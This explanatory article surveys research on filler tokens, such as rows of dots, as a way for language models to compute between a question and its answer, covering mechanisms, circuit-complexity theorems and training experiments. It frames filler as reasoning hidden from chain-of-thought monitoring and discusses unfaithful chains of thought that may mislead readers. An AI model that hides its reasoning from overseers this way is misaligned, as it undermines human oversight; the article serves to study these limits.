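# Filler tokens as hidden computation, and the model scale at which they begin to help

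## What filler tokens are and how they differ from a chain of thought

A filler token is a meaningless piece of text, such as a dot or a number in a count, that a researcher places between a question and a language model's answer. The filler is the same for every question, so it contains no information about any particular one, but each extra token gives the model one more position at which to compute before it answers. Filler matters mainly to AI safety researchers, because one common way to supervise a model is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If a model can do part of that reasoning while processing filler tokens, someone reading the text won't see that part.

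### One question, three ways to answer it

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tests large language models on questions such as "What is the atomic number of silicon plus 62?" A model has to recall that silicon's atomic number is 14, then add 62 to get 76.

When the model must answer immediately, the prompt gives the question followed by the word "Answer:", and the model's next output is a number. With filler, ten dots separate the question from "Answer:". With a chain of thought, the model writes something like "Silicon has atomic number 14, and 14 plus 62 is 76" before answering.

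*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) sets out the same three conditions. Comparing filler with an immediate answer isolates the effect of the filler, since both give the reader only a number. In both cases the network has to do the recall and addition internally, but the dots give it more positions in which to do them. Uplift is the accuracy with filler minus the accuracy with an immediate answer, on the same problems.

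Chat models often write out steps unasked, so experimenters have to prevent this. Brauer and colleagues instruct the model to reply with just the number, and they include five few-shot examples, which are solved problems placed before the real one in the prompt. One example asks for the age at which Søren Kierkegaard died plus 96, then shows the ten dots, then 138. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, also use prefill, which is text the experimenter writes into the model's turn before the model continues. They prefill the filler and the word "Answer:", so the model has little left to write except the number.

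### How a dot can hold a result

A language model works on tokens, which can be words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. A text's token count can differ from the number of items a reader would count. Counting from 1 to 100, for example, takes about 200 tokens on the models that Baherwani and colleagues tested. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. One run through the whole stack is called a forward pass. In DeepSeek V3, one of the models that Brauer and colleagues studied, each vector has 7,168 numbers and the stack has about 60 layers.

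Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think Before You Speak*, write out what a layer does to the vector at position k. Leaving aside a step that rescales the numbers, it comes to this:

aₖ = vₖ + Attention(vₖ; v₁, …, vₖ)

vₖ′ = aₖ + Feedforward(aₖ)

Attention moves information between positions. The model computes a query at position k and a key and a value at every position it may read from, then averages the values, weighting each by how well its key matches the query. It adds the result to the vector already at position k. The feedforward step uses only this updated vector and adds its own result to it. The running vector that every layer reads from and adds to is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model uses the final vector at the last position to sample the next token.

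The list in the first line stops at k because of causal masking, which lets each position read only from itself and earlier positions. Later text therefore cannot change earlier vectors, so the model computes each position's keys and values once and stores them in the KV cache for every later position to read.

These mechanisms are enough for a dot to carry an intermediate result that doesn't appear in the visible text. Suppose that at the fourth dot, attention in a middle layer picks up "atomic number" and "silicon" from the question. The feedforward step can turn these into 14 and add it to the dot's residual stream. The next layer computes the dot's key and value from that stream and stores both in the KV cache. In that same layer, attention at the answer position can retrieve the 14 from the cache, and later layers can add the 62.

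The path is simplified, but Brauer and colleagues found a rough version of it in DeepSeek V3. With filler, the answer position attended less to the question and more to the dots, while the dots attended to the question. Ten dots give a model of that size about 600 extra vectors to work with.

Identical dots can do different jobs. They start from the same vector, but the model also has information about each dot's position, and each dot has one more dot before it than the last. Pfau and colleagues describe how dots can divide the work in a puzzle where the model must say whether any three items in a list add up to zero (digit by digit, ignoring carries). Each dot adds a different pair of items in one layer and checks in the next whether a third item brings the sum to zero. The answer position then checks whether any dot found a match.

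A chain of thought uses the same layers but feeds intermediate results back through them. When the model writes "14", that token goes back in at the first layer, and every layer is available again to work on it. For M written tokens and L layers, Goyal and colleagues put the longest chain of operations at roughly M × L. This length is the serial depth of the computation, the number of steps that each need the result of the one before. A row of dots leaves the serial depth at L. Dots add width, the amount of computation that can run in parallel, so they cannot replace a long derivation in which each step depends on the last.

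### Why the filler has to come after the question

If the dots come before the question, their keys and values are fixed before the model reads it. The answer position can still attend to the dots, but they contain no information about the question.

In experiments, filler placed before the question has helped little or not at all. Baherwani and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 four-digit multiplications with the word "pause" repeated before or after the question. It scored 80.7% with the filler after the question, 73.4% with the filler before it, and 71.8% when it answered immediately. On nested arithmetic, it scored slightly lower with filler before the question than when it answered immediately. Brauer and colleagues also found no improvement from filler placed before the question.

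The argument depends on causal masking, which not every set-up uses throughout. In Goyal and colleagues' finetuning experiments, the model attends to the whole input in both directions before it starts to answer, so a dummy token placed before the question can use information from it. Even so, tokens placed after the question mostly worked better than tokens placed before it.

### What counts as filler

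Strictly, a filler token is a token between the question and the answer that belongs to a sequence identical for every problem. A reader who knows the sequence in advance learns nothing about the problem from seeing it. Filler can still consist of meaningful text. Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds, including Fibonacci numbers, digits of pi, US states and a list of animals. The words "cat dog bear" have meaning, but they count as filler because the same list, cut to the same length, follows every question. Even the random numbers they used stay the same from one problem to the next. Several things that resemble filler don't meet this definition, or meet it only under certain conditions.

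Repeating the question is the technique most similar to adding filler tokens. Because of causal masking, the model processes "silicon" in our example before "plus 62" has appeared. A second copy of the question fixes this, because each token in the copy can attend to the whole original. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025), repeating the prompt won 47 of 70 comparisons and lost none. Pfau and colleagues count repetition as filler because copying a question takes hardly any computation. It is not filler under the strict definition, because the repeated tokens contain all the information in the question. There is also some reason to think this content matters, since the method in *PARTREP* (2026) repeats only the tokens that are hardest to predict from their surroundings and keeps most of the gain from repeating everything. Uplift from a repeated question is therefore weak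 evidence about whether dots help.

The model can also write the filler itself. Each dot it writes is fed back into the first layer like any other written token, but because it is only a dot, it adds no serial depth. If the model follows the instruction exactly, the filler carries no more information than a prefilled row. But models do not always comply. Brauer and colleagues had Kimi K2.5 write its own dots before solving small systems of equations. In 1,300 attempts, it skipped the dots 21% of the time, wrote the wrong number of them 7% of the time and reasoned in words 1% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 complied much less often when Baherwani and colleagues asked it to count before answering, with explicit reasoning in about 60% of its outputs. Whether the filler appears at all may depend on the problem, so discarding noncompliant outputs can create a selection effect, because the remaining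 problems may be the easier ones.

Once the model chooses how many dots to write, the row is no longer strictly filler, because its length can carry information. Fourteen dots after the silicon question would give the atomic number. A free choice of 0 to 127 dots can carry seven bits, enough to identify any element. Even if the model doesn't use the length as a code, writing longer rows for harder problems puts information about the problem in the visible text. Brauer and colleagues avoided this by scoring only the 927 attempts that followed the format.

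Pause tokens pass the test. Developers add these special tokens to a model's vocabulary and train the model to use their positions for computation. Goyal and colleagues use a single pause token, whose vector adds 1,024 parameters to a one-billion-parameter model, and append the same number of copies to every input in a given task. Training changes what the network does at those positions, but the visible tokens still carry no information about the problem. Letting the model decide how long to pause would raise the same objection as letting it choose the number of dots.

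The visible tokens do not distinguish filler from an attention sink. The weights that attention gives to different positions must add up to one, so when there is nothing useful to read, the surplus often lands on the first token of the text. That token may be the same in every prompt, and it is as uninformative to a reader as a dot. The difference is in the hidden vectors, since a sink takes up attention without supplying anything specific to the problem. To check that filler does more than this, Brauer and colleagues copied the stored keys and values of the dots from one problem into another. The first problem's answer became much more likely in the second, which would not have happened if the dots were only sinks.

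Some filler may still act like a sink or a cue. On one multiplication test, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler tokens from attending to anything before them, and Qwen3-235B kept nearly all of its small gain even though the filler could no longer process the question. They also found that lists of animals or fruits made a related model, Qwen3.5-397B, stop using its short answer format, and its accuracy fell from 90.6% to almost zero. The strict definition requires only that the tokens' text contains no information about the problem, so it doesn't specify how the tokens affect the answer.

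The hardest case is a chain of thought that does not reflect the reasoning behind the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested for this by altering what a model had written. In one example, the correct steps lead to 7.2%. When they changed a figure in one step, the working came to 6%, which was not among the options, and the model answered 4.67%. The text clearly affected the answer in that instance. On three of their eight tasks, however, the chain of thought changed the final answer less than 10% of the time. The model may have settled on the answer before writing the chain of thought, hidden information in its phrasing, or computed something at those positions that the text does not mention.

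That last possibility connects filler tokens to unfaithful reasoning. Every token in a chain of thought has a residual stream and an entry in the KV cache, just as a dot does, so the model can still compute its answer out of sight, whatever the text is. Pfau and colleagues therefore treat filler as the limit case of an unfaithful chain of thought. Unlike a row of dots, which describes no reasoning, an unfaithful chain of thought carries information about the problem, often a good deal of it, and can mislead a reader about how the model reached its answer.

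A model given a row of dots will not necessarily make use of it. When Lanham and colleagues replaced the chain of thought with dots in a 175-billion-parameter model, accuracy did not rise. A year later, Pfau and colleagues trained a 34-million-parameter model to depend on the dots. By 2026, Brauer and colleagues and Baherwani and colleagues had each measured improvements in several large models that they had not trained to use filler tokens. These results raise the questions of when a model can use such positions, and whether the ability comes with scale or with something else that changed between 2023 and 2026.

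## What extra token positions can and cannot compute

Filler tokens add width to a model's computation but no serial depth. Most theoretical results about them concern what a model gains from the extra width and which problems still require more depth than it has.

### Width and serial depth

In a model with 60 layers, putting 100 dots between the question and the answer adds 100 × 60 = 6,000 layer computations. Every layer updates the vector at every dot, but the serial depth is still 60 layers.

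The computation can be viewed as a grid, with token positions running from left to right and layers from bottom to top. When layer 12 updates the vector at a dot, it can use what layer 11 produced at that dot and at every earlier position, but not what layer 12 produced at another dot. Information can therefore move straight up, or up and to the right, but never sideways within a layer or down. Each step in a chain of dependent steps uses up one layer, so in a 60-layer model the chain reaches the top after 60 steps, however many token positions there are.

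If the model writes 100 tokens of reasoning instead, it does the same 6,000 layer computations, but each written token re-enters at layer 1, so a chain of computation can run through every column in turn, for about 6,000 layers. Little information passes between columns this way, since only the identity of one token goes from the top of one column to the bottom of the next.

The dots also take less time than reasoning tokens. They are fixed in advance, so a computer can process all 100 columns together, one layer at a time. Reasoning tokens have to come one by one, because the model can't process a token it hasn't yet chosen. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, study filler, which they call padding, as an alternative to a chain of thought that avoids this wait. Processing the columns together also limits what filler can compute, because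 no column can use another's finished result.

If the model can choose between symbols, it can again pass information from its top layer back to layer 1. A model that could write either a dot or a dash at each position could send back one bit each time. A long row of these symbols might carry a serial calculation that no reader could follow, but the row would no longer be filler.

### When the second step starts too late

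Serial depth matters even for short questions. In the silicon question, the model cannot add 62 until it has found 14. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied which layers carry out such steps. To complete a query like "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon (the "bridge entity"), and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. They built 82,020 of these two-hop queries from Wikidata and tested six models with 32 to 80 layers. For each model, they removed queries it could answer by a shortcut, such as answering "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of Imagine is".

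Biran and colleagues tested when an entity appears by copying a vector from the model's run on the query into a second prompt, designed to make the model describe what the vector represents. If the model then wrote about John Lennon, they concluded that the vector encoded him. In the 32-layer Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity first became readable at about layer 9 on average, at the last token of the song's title. The final answer first became readable at about layer 13 or 14, at the last token of the query. In between, mostly in the middle layers, information about the bridge entity moved from the title to the end of the query.

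Those averages come from queries that the model answered correctly. Biran and colleagues also collected queries that a model got wrong although it could answer each half separately. On these, Llama 3 8B reached the bridge entity at about layer 12 and the final answer, where it appeared at all, at about layer 17. The bridge entity appeared later in the failures than in the correct answers in four of the six models, and slightly earlier in the other two. The method found the bridge entity in only 41% to 78% of cases, so each average leaves out many queries.

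Completing the first step late can make the model fail because layers differ in which facts they can supply. If the layers that could turn "John Lennon" into "Yoko Ono" come early, and Lennon reaches the end of the query only in a later layer, the model has already passed the layers it needs. Biran and colleagues tested this explanation with back-patching, in which they recorded a vector at a late layer, ran the same query again, and inserted the vector at the same position in an earlier layer. This let the model apply some of its layers to the vector a second time. Depending on the model and the position, it produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the queries the model had originally answered incorrectly.

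These figures are an upper limit, because Biran and colleagues counted a query as recovered if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has nearly 500 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, so some of the successes may be luck, and nobody could know the right pair in advance. Still, recovery on this scale suggests that many of the failures came from the order of computation across the layers.

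Fixed filler does not provide this second pass. If a representation of Lennon first appears at layer 12, the model can use it at a dot's position only from layer 13 upwards, and 99 more dots would have the same limit. Writing "John Lennon" as a reasoning token does what back-patching does, since it makes the information available from the first layer.

Dots might also help by doing lookups in parallel. A single position has a limited number of attention heads and a vector of limited size, so it may have to leave some lookups to later layers. Several dots could do those lookups in the same layer and finish the first step sooner. Dots could also look up possible answers before the first step is finished. One might look up John Lennon's wife and another Paul McCartney's before any position has determined who performed the song, and the answer position would then choose between them. This requires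 one dot per candidate but saves some layers. Biran and colleagues used no filler, so their results don't show that models do either of these things. But the gains that Brauer and colleagues measured on questions like the silicon one must have some explanation of this kind, because the dots cannot have added layers.

### Comparing transformers with circuits

Theorists investigate the limits of such parallel work by comparing transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates that turn a string of bits into a yes or a no. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so theorists study families with one circuit for each length n and ask how size and depth grow with n.

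AC0 is the class of problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve when depth stays constant and size grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length n. The AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs. TC0 also allows threshold gates, which output 1 when more than a set number of their inputs are 1 (more than half, for a majority gate). Threshold gates let a circuit count. Parity, the problem of deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s, is in TC0 but not in AC0.

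A transformer resembles a TC0 circuit because its number of layers stays the same however long the text is, and attention can count by averaging over positions. Theorists had already shown that a transformer answering immediately can solve only problems in TC0, provided the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. Pfau and colleagues point out that the argument also covers filler. A transformer reading n tokens corresponds to a threshold circuit of constant depth and polynomial size. Adding n² or n³ dots makes the circuit bigger, but its size is still polynomial in n and its depth does not change, so filler cannot take a model beyond TC0. Pfau and colleagues left open whether filler could let a model solve every problem in TC0.

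### A token for every case

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers with polynomially many filler tokens solve exactly the problems in TC0. They assume idealised attention, which puts all its weight on the best-matching positions and divides it equally when several tie. They also let numerical precision grow with the logarithm of the input length, and they require a single set of weights to work for inputs of every length.

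The proof uses the fact that any problem in TC0 has an equivalent logical formula about positions in the input. The formula is built from phrases such as "there is a position i", "for every position i" and "for most pairs of positions i and j". If it has k variables, there are nᵏ ways to assign positions to them. Merrill and Sabharwal give each assignment its own filler token.

A small example is checking whether any letter occurs twice in "baca". The formula is true if two positions i and j, with i before j, hold the same letter. Each variable can take any of four positions, which gives 16 combinations, with one filler token for each. At the token for i = 2 and j = 4, the model retrieves both letters, which are both "a", and records "true". It records "false" at the other 15.

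The model next evaluates "there is a position j". Each token averages the records of the four tokens that share its i. For i = 2, one record in four is true, so the average is 1/4. Any average above 1/8 means that at least one record was true, so the tokens for i = 2 now record "true". Another layer does the same for i and gives the answer. For "every position", the average has to exceed 7/8, and for "most pairs" it has to exceed 1/2. The number of layers depends on how deeply the formula nests these phrases, so it stays the same as the input grows.

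The dots are identical, so each dot's assignment has to come from its position in the row. Counting from 0, token 7 is 1 × 4 + 3, so its digits in base 4 are 1 and 3. These digits give the second and fourth letters, also counting from 0.

Ordinary attention already compares every pair of positions, so this puzzle does not really need filler. Filler becomes useful when a formula involves three or more positions at once, as in the puzzle about three numbers that sum to zero. For a 100-token question, the filler needed rises from a million tokens with three variables to 100 million with four, whereas the silicon prompt has ten dots.

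### A token for every gate

London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, reached TC0 by a more direct route. They assign one filler token to each gate and each wire of a circuit. The position encodings, which are vectors that mark each token's position, encode the circuit's wiring. Two transformer layers simulate each circuit layer. In the first, each wire token copies the value at the start of its wire. In the second, each gate token averages the values on its incoming wires, and the feedforward step turns the average into a 0 or a 1.

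An OR gate outputs 1 if the average is above zero. For an AND gate, the wire tokens first swap 0 and 1, and the gate outputs 1 only if the average is zero, meaning every original input was 1.

London and Kanade found that what a model can compute with filler depends on its numerical precision. If the number of bits in each value grows with the logarithm of the input length, the model can count accurately, and polynomially many filler tokens let it solve every problem in TC0. If the number of bits is constant, the model can tell whether any input was 1 but can't count without limit, and with filler it can solve exactly the problems in AC0. This second result assumes that sums too large to represent stay at the maximum value instead of wrapping round to a small one.

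They could also show that, at constant precision, filler lets transformers solve more problems. A transformer without filler corresponds to circuits whose size stays below some fixed power of n. Whatever that power is, AC0 contains problems that need larger circuits, so no transformer without filler can solve them. With filler, the row of tokens can be as long as the problem requires.

The proof of this strict separation allows different weights for every input length. When one efficient procedure must generate all the weights, London and Kanade prove a separation only between transformers of the same fixed depth, and only with more than polynomially many filler tokens. They prove no separation at logarithmic precision, because nobody knows how to show that problems in TC0 need large enough threshold circuits. Transformers without filler might therefore be able to solve everything in TC0,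 although few theorists would expect it.

*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) shows that these results do not depend on most of the idealisations behind them. Padded transformers compute the same classes of problems with idealised attention as with the softmax attention that ordinary transformers use. The length of the vectors doesn't matter either, as long as each position has enough bits in total to distinguish it from the others. For a million positions, 20 bits are enough. A constant-precision model stays within AC0 even with longer vectors, and precision beyond the logarithm of the input length adds no computational power.

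It still matters whether precision grows with the input and how many layers the model applies. Svete and colleagues also conjecture that transformers of modest size without filler cannot solve every problem in the full classes, which would extend London and Kanade's separation. They assume fixed-point arithmetic and warn that their upper limits may not hold for floating-point numbers, which most language models use.

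### Parity in two layers

London and Kanade also trained a transformer with two layers, four attention heads and vectors of 32 numbers to compute the parity of strings of 20 to 300 bits.

A threshold circuit can compute the parity of an n-bit string in two layers. The first layer has n gates, and gate k outputs 1 if the string contains at least k 1s. The second layer alternately adds and subtracts these outputs, which gives 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 if it is even. For the string 1011, the first layer gives 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the second gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the number of 1s is odd.

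Every gate in the first layer needs the whole string as input. With causal masking, only the last token can attend to the whole string, so that one position would have to compute all n gates. London and Kanade added n pause tokens after the string, one for each gate.

Without pause tokens, the causally masked model performed at chance by 100 bits. When London and Kanade removed the mask, so that every position could attend to the whole string, the model stayed nearly perfect up to 200 bits. Keeping the mask and adding pause tokens worked better than removing it. These results are averages over three training runs.

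The unmasked model's success suggests that much of the benefit came from getting around the mask, which repeating a question also does. Merrill and Sabharwal prove more generally that a masked transformer can reproduce an unmasked one with the same number of layers, L, if it has L × n filler tokens. They divide the filler into blocks of n tokens, and each block carries out one layer of the unmasked model by reading the block before it. But getting around the mask cannot be the whole explanation for parity, since the model with pause tokens also beat the unmasked one. London and Kanade suggest that separate positions for partial results make it easier for attention to route information.

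The comparison is weakened because the two models differed in their training signal as well as in their tokens. When the models received feedback only on their final answer, none of them did better than chance at any length, so London and Kanade gave them extra labels during training. They trained the model with pause tokens to output, at the k-th pause token, whether the string contained at least k 1s, which is what gate k computes. The masked model without pause tokens had no positions where it could learn this, so they trained it to output the parity of the bits so far, a task in which each answer builds on the one before. The experiment shows that two layers can use the extra width when training includes labels for the intermediate results, but it doesn't show that a model would discover the method by itself.

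### Problems that need more layers

Some problems appear to lie outside TC0, and if they do, a transformer cannot solve them even with filler tokens. Examples include graph connectivity, which asks whether a set of links contains a route from one point to another, and composing permutations, such as finding where five cards end up after a long series of shuffles. Pfau and colleagues also list evaluating Boolean formulas. Nobody has proved that TC0 excludes these problems, but standard conjectures in complexity theory imply it. With a chain of thought of polynomial length, a transformer can solve all of them, along with every other problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

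"Outside TC0" describes what happens as inputs grow without limit, so a model with a fixed number of layers may still solve such a problem at a given size. Suppose a 60-layer model has to combine 1,000 shuffles. Following the cards through one shuffle after another takes 1,000 dependent steps, far more than 60 layers allow. With enough width, however, the model could combine neighboring shuffles in pairs, all at the same time, leaving 500 shuffles, then 250, and only one after ten rounds. If each round takes a few layers, the whole calculation fits within the 60 layers.

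Extra token positions can therefore sometimes reduce the number of sequential steps a problem needs. But each doubling of the list adds another round, while the model's number of layers is fixed, so a long enough list will need more rounds than the model can perform. If the conjectures hold, no other method would let a fixed number of layers handle lists of every length. They do not imply that a 60-layer model must fail on 1,000 shuffles or on a graph of moderate size.

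Merrill and Sabharwal let the depth grow as well. They show that a looped transformer, which runs the same block of layers several times before answering, can solve graph connectivity with filler if the number of repetitions grows with the logarithm of the input length. Much as with shuffles, a few rounds are enough because each round doubles the length of the routes checked, so 1,000 points need only about ten rounds. The loop carries out these rounds, and the filler holds the many combinations of points that the model has to check in each one.

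London and Kanade prove that width cannot replace depth in general. For any given number of layers, constant-precision transformers with some larger number of layers can solve strictly more problems, even when both may use any polynomial number of filler tokens. Unlike the claims about graphs and permutations, this result does not depend on an unproved conjecture.

### What the theorems leave open about trained models

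All these proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. London and Kanade say this explicitly, as do Svete and colleagues. London and Kanade's construction is the furthest from practice, because its position encodings contain the plan of a circuit for one specific problem. A language model's position encodings serve every task, so a trained model would have to build its circuit from its weights and the prompt. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction is closer to practice in this respect, because it uses no position encodings and recovers each token's place from causal attention. But its weights still implement a single formula that the designer knows in advance.

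The theorems also have little bearing on short rows of filler. Svete and colleagues note that existing constructions do not establish the smallest amount of filler that a given problem needs. Merrill and Sabharwal classify transformers by the power of n at which their filler grows, so a model with ten dots falls into the same class as a model with none. The theorems therefore don't imply that ten dots will help a large model, or that they won't. If the dots do help, the cause lies in how that particular model uses its layers and attention, and only experiments can identify it.

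### Is this hidden serial reasoning?

When a model answers the silicon question correctly after ten dots, it has in one sense done hidden serial reasoning, because it found 14 before it added 62 and wrote neither step down. But it does the same when it answers immediately. The dots may have made the steps more reliable or let the first finish earlier, but they did not provide the depth that the steps used.

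The phrase "hidden computation" is misleading if it suggests that more dots allow a longer hidden derivation, as more written tokens allow a longer written one. An experimenter could test this by separately varying the number of dots and the number of dependent steps in a problem. If dots lengthened the chain, adding more would let the model solve problems with more and more steps. If dots add only width, extra dots should eventually stop helping, and the model should fail beyond some number of steps unless it has more layers or uses a more parallel method.

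Whether a parallel method exists depends on the problem. Pfau and colleagues call reasoning instance-adaptive when a later step depends on what an earlier one found, as when someone tries one approach, sees it fail and uses that failure to choose the next. A model can't use dots to follow such a path beyond the depth of its layers, but it can use them to explore every branch at once if there are few enough. With ten options at each step, three steps make 1,000 branches and six steps make a million, so even a long row of dots soon becomes too short.

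## Why a small transformer does not learn to use filler by itself

The claim that filler helps only after special training comes from experiments by Pfau and colleagues in 2024. Commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 had gained nothing from filler dots on common question-answering and mathematics benchmarks. Either transformers could not use filler at all, or the benchmarks and the models' training data were unsuitable. To find out, Pfau and colleagues trained small models from scratch on puzzles designed to need the extra positions that filler provides.

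### The 3SUM puzzle

The main puzzle, 3SUM, is to determine whether any three items in a list add up to zero. Each item is a tuple, or short row of digits. Tuples are added one position at a time, modulo 10, so 7 + 2 + 1 gives 0.

One of their instances has four tuples: A = 05, B = 75, C = 22 and D = 13. The answer is "True" because the first digits of B, C and D add up to 10, and so do their second digits. One way to find this is to add the tuples in pairs and then, for each pair, look for a third tuple that brings both sums to 10.

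| Pair | Sum | Tuple needed to reach 00 | In the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | 70 | 30 | no |
| A + C | 27 | 83 | no |
| A + D | 18 | 92 | no |
| B + C | 97 | 13 | yes, D |
| B + D | 88 | 22 | yes, C |
| C + D | 35 | 75 | yes, B |

The match turns up three times because any two members of the triple need the third.

Six dots could do all of this, one for each pair. The fourth dot, for example, would store 97 in one layer and find D in the next, and the answer position would read the match from it. No dot depends on another dot's result, so a longer list requires more dots but not more layers.

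Without dots, the model has to do the same work at the positions of the tuples and the answer. Four tuples form only 4 triples, but twelve form 220. Since an attention layer relates positions in pairs, Pfau and colleagues reasoned that a few layers could not handle a long enough list. They present this as a heuristic. The formal estimate they cite would allow a small transformer to handle lists of up to 10,000 tuples, which they consider unrealistic.

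### What the small model learned

Pfau and colleagues used a scaled-down Llama with 34 million parameters, four layers and random starting weights. They trained it on 10 million problems and tested it on 2,000. In half of the training sequences, dots stood between the problem and the answer. In the other half, a written chain of thought went through the pairs in a fixed order, as in the table ("AB 70 AC 27" and so on). The chain for the instance above ends with "CD B", where B replaces the sum 35 to report the match. For comparison, they trained another model to answer immediately, with 25 passes over its data instead of five.

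On lists of six three-digit tuples, the transformer could learn the puzzle with or without filler. On lists of twelve, the model with filler scored 100% and the immediate-answer model scored 66%, which the paper describes as near random. The results on the short lists show that the immediate-answer model could handle the task's format.

Longer tuples had a similar effect to longer lists. With eight tuples, filler helped only when each tuple had at least six digits, while with ten tuples three digits were enough. Pfau and colleagues ran these tests because more complex tuples could produce a gap without more dots. The number of dots grew with the square of the list's length, and a model with many more layers might have needed impractically many. They expected integer addition to be too simple to reveal a benefit in large models. That expectation has not held up, since Brauer and colleagues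 measured a rise from 54% to about 72% in DeepSeek V3 on questions like the silicon one.

Filler has a different use in the other puzzle, 2SUM-Transform. The model has to count the pairs of tuples that add up to zero, which a transformer can normally do in a single pass. To make this harder, Pfau and colleagues shifted every digit using one of ten sets of random offsets, and identified the set only in the last token of the input. The model therefore can't decode the tuples while it processes them, and needs later positions to do so.

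The best of five runs reached 95.1% accuracy with a chain of thought that wrote out the decoded tuples, 93.6% with filler, and 78.7% with an immediate answer. The best run is reported for each condition because accuracy varied a good deal between runs. By this measure, filler gave about 90% of the chain of thought's improvement over an immediate answer. The immediate-answer model had probably learned little beyond which answers are common, since models reached 75% within their first pass through the data.

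However, the filler in 2SUM-Transform was the disguised list, repeated with dots in between. Under the strict definition this is a repeated question, so the result is weaker evidence about contentless tokens than the 3SUM result.

### Do the dots hold the partial results?

Accuracy alone doesn't show where a model does its computation, so Pfau and colleagues ran a further test on a model they had trained on lists of 14 tuples with 184 filler tokens. They froze everything except the last attention layer, then retrained that layer to give the answer from fewer filler tokens. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of filler tokens and reached 98% with 60% of them. This fits the pairwise method, because 14 tuples form 91 pairs, about half the number of filler tokens available.

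A retrained layer might do some of the calculation itself, so the researchers repeated the test on a puzzle with ten one-digit tuples, which a model of this size can solve immediately. The retrained layer scored 100% on this puzzle with 2% of the dots, the smallest share they tried. More dots therefore helped only on the puzzle the model could not solve immediately, as expected if the frozen layers had stored needed results at the dots.

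This test doesn't identify what information the dots hold. *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Bharadwaj, 2024) investigated this in a model of the same size and design, using the logit lens, which passes an intermediate state through the model's output layer to see which tokens rank highest. In the first two layers, the top-ranked tokens at the filler positions were mostly numbers from the written reasoning. In the last layer, the dot ranked first and the numbers often ranked second.

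The model may not have needed those numbers. Its lists had only seven tuples, and a model can learn to answer immediately for lists of up to six. Half of its training sequences had written reasoning in place of the dots, so the numbers could partly be leftover predictions of what a chain of thought would contain. Bharadwaj showed that a simple readout can find the hidden steps, but did not test whether the answer depends on them.

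### Two training methods that failed

The main evidence that filler requires special training comes from experiments in which Pfau and colleagues changed the training data. They first removed the written chains and trained only on sequences with dots. On lists of 14 tuples, accuracy stayed at about 71% in all three runs, no better than with an immediate answer. The same network had learned lists of this length when half of its training sequences contained written chains, so training on dots alone failed to find suitable weights even though they existed.

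The network learns by predicting each next token and adjusting its weights according to the error, which gives it little guidance on how to use filler. In a written chain, every pair sum is a target, so if the network gets B + C wrong, the error shows which calculation failed. In a row of dots, the next token is another dot, which the network can predict perfectly whatever else it computes. The only informative target is the word "True" or "False" at the end. A wrong answer there doesn't show which of the 91 additions failed, or that the network should use the dots to add pairs.

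Mixing in written chains avoids this problem because every sum in the chain depends only on the input. The network can learn to compute B + C at a particular position without using A + B, which comes earlier in the chain. When dots replace the text, the same weights can presumably do the same additions at the same positions.

Pfau and colleagues then tried chains that lack this property. Each chain includes a triple only if its first digits add up to zero modulo 10, and only then goes on to the second digits. If A is changed to 15 in the earlier instance, A, B and C pass the first test (1 + 7 + 2) but fail the second (5 + 5 + 2 gives 2), while B, C and D pass both. The other two triples never appear, because their first digits give 9 and 4.

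These chains reach the same answers as the parallel ones, but the content of each position depends on earlier results. For example, the second triple is BCD in this problem but could be ABD in another. A dot in that position would need the results of checks that other dots are still computing in the same layers.

When these chains made up the other half of the training data, filler did not help in eight of nine runs on lists of 10, 12 and 14 tuples. In the remaining run, with ten tuples, accuracy exceeded 95%. But this model still scored 93.0% with a tenth of the dots, so it hardly used them.

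This failure matters more for language models than the first, because most written reasoning has this dependent form. London and Kanade also observe that training data for reasoning tends to consist of sequential steps, and conclude that a model is unlikely to learn to reason deceptively over filler tokens by default.

The failures also weaken one part of the original argument. Networks that had the capacity to solve the puzzle with dots still got stuck at 71%, so the immediate-answer model's 66% does not by itself prove that a four-layer model can't solve the puzzle immediately. That model may also have failed to learn something it could express. Pfau and colleagues made this less likely by giving it five times as much training. In the experiments on tuple length, they also added written chains to its data, which made it stronger but did not close the gap.

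### Learning from the final answer alone

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* reports that training failed in a small number of runs, which leaves open whether a longer run or a better optimizer would have succeeded. For parity, there is a proof that training on the final answer alone is not enough. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study a version in which the label depends on a secret selection of k of the n input bits, which the network has to identify from examples.

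There are about 145 million ways to select 16 bits from 30. A network that has identified 15 of the 16 still predicts no better than a coin toss, because the missing bit reverses the answer half the time. Gradient descent follows small reductions in error, but here the error does not fall until the whole selection is correct. Huang and colleagues build on a theorem by Kim and Suzuki, which shows that no training procedure limited to a polynomial number of examples and slightly inexact gradients can do appreciably better than guessing.

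Intermediate steps remove this obstacle. If the training data gives the parity of each pair of selected bits, then of each pair of pairs, and so on, every target depends on only two earlier values, which the network can find separately. For 16 bits, there are eight results at the first level, then four, two and one.

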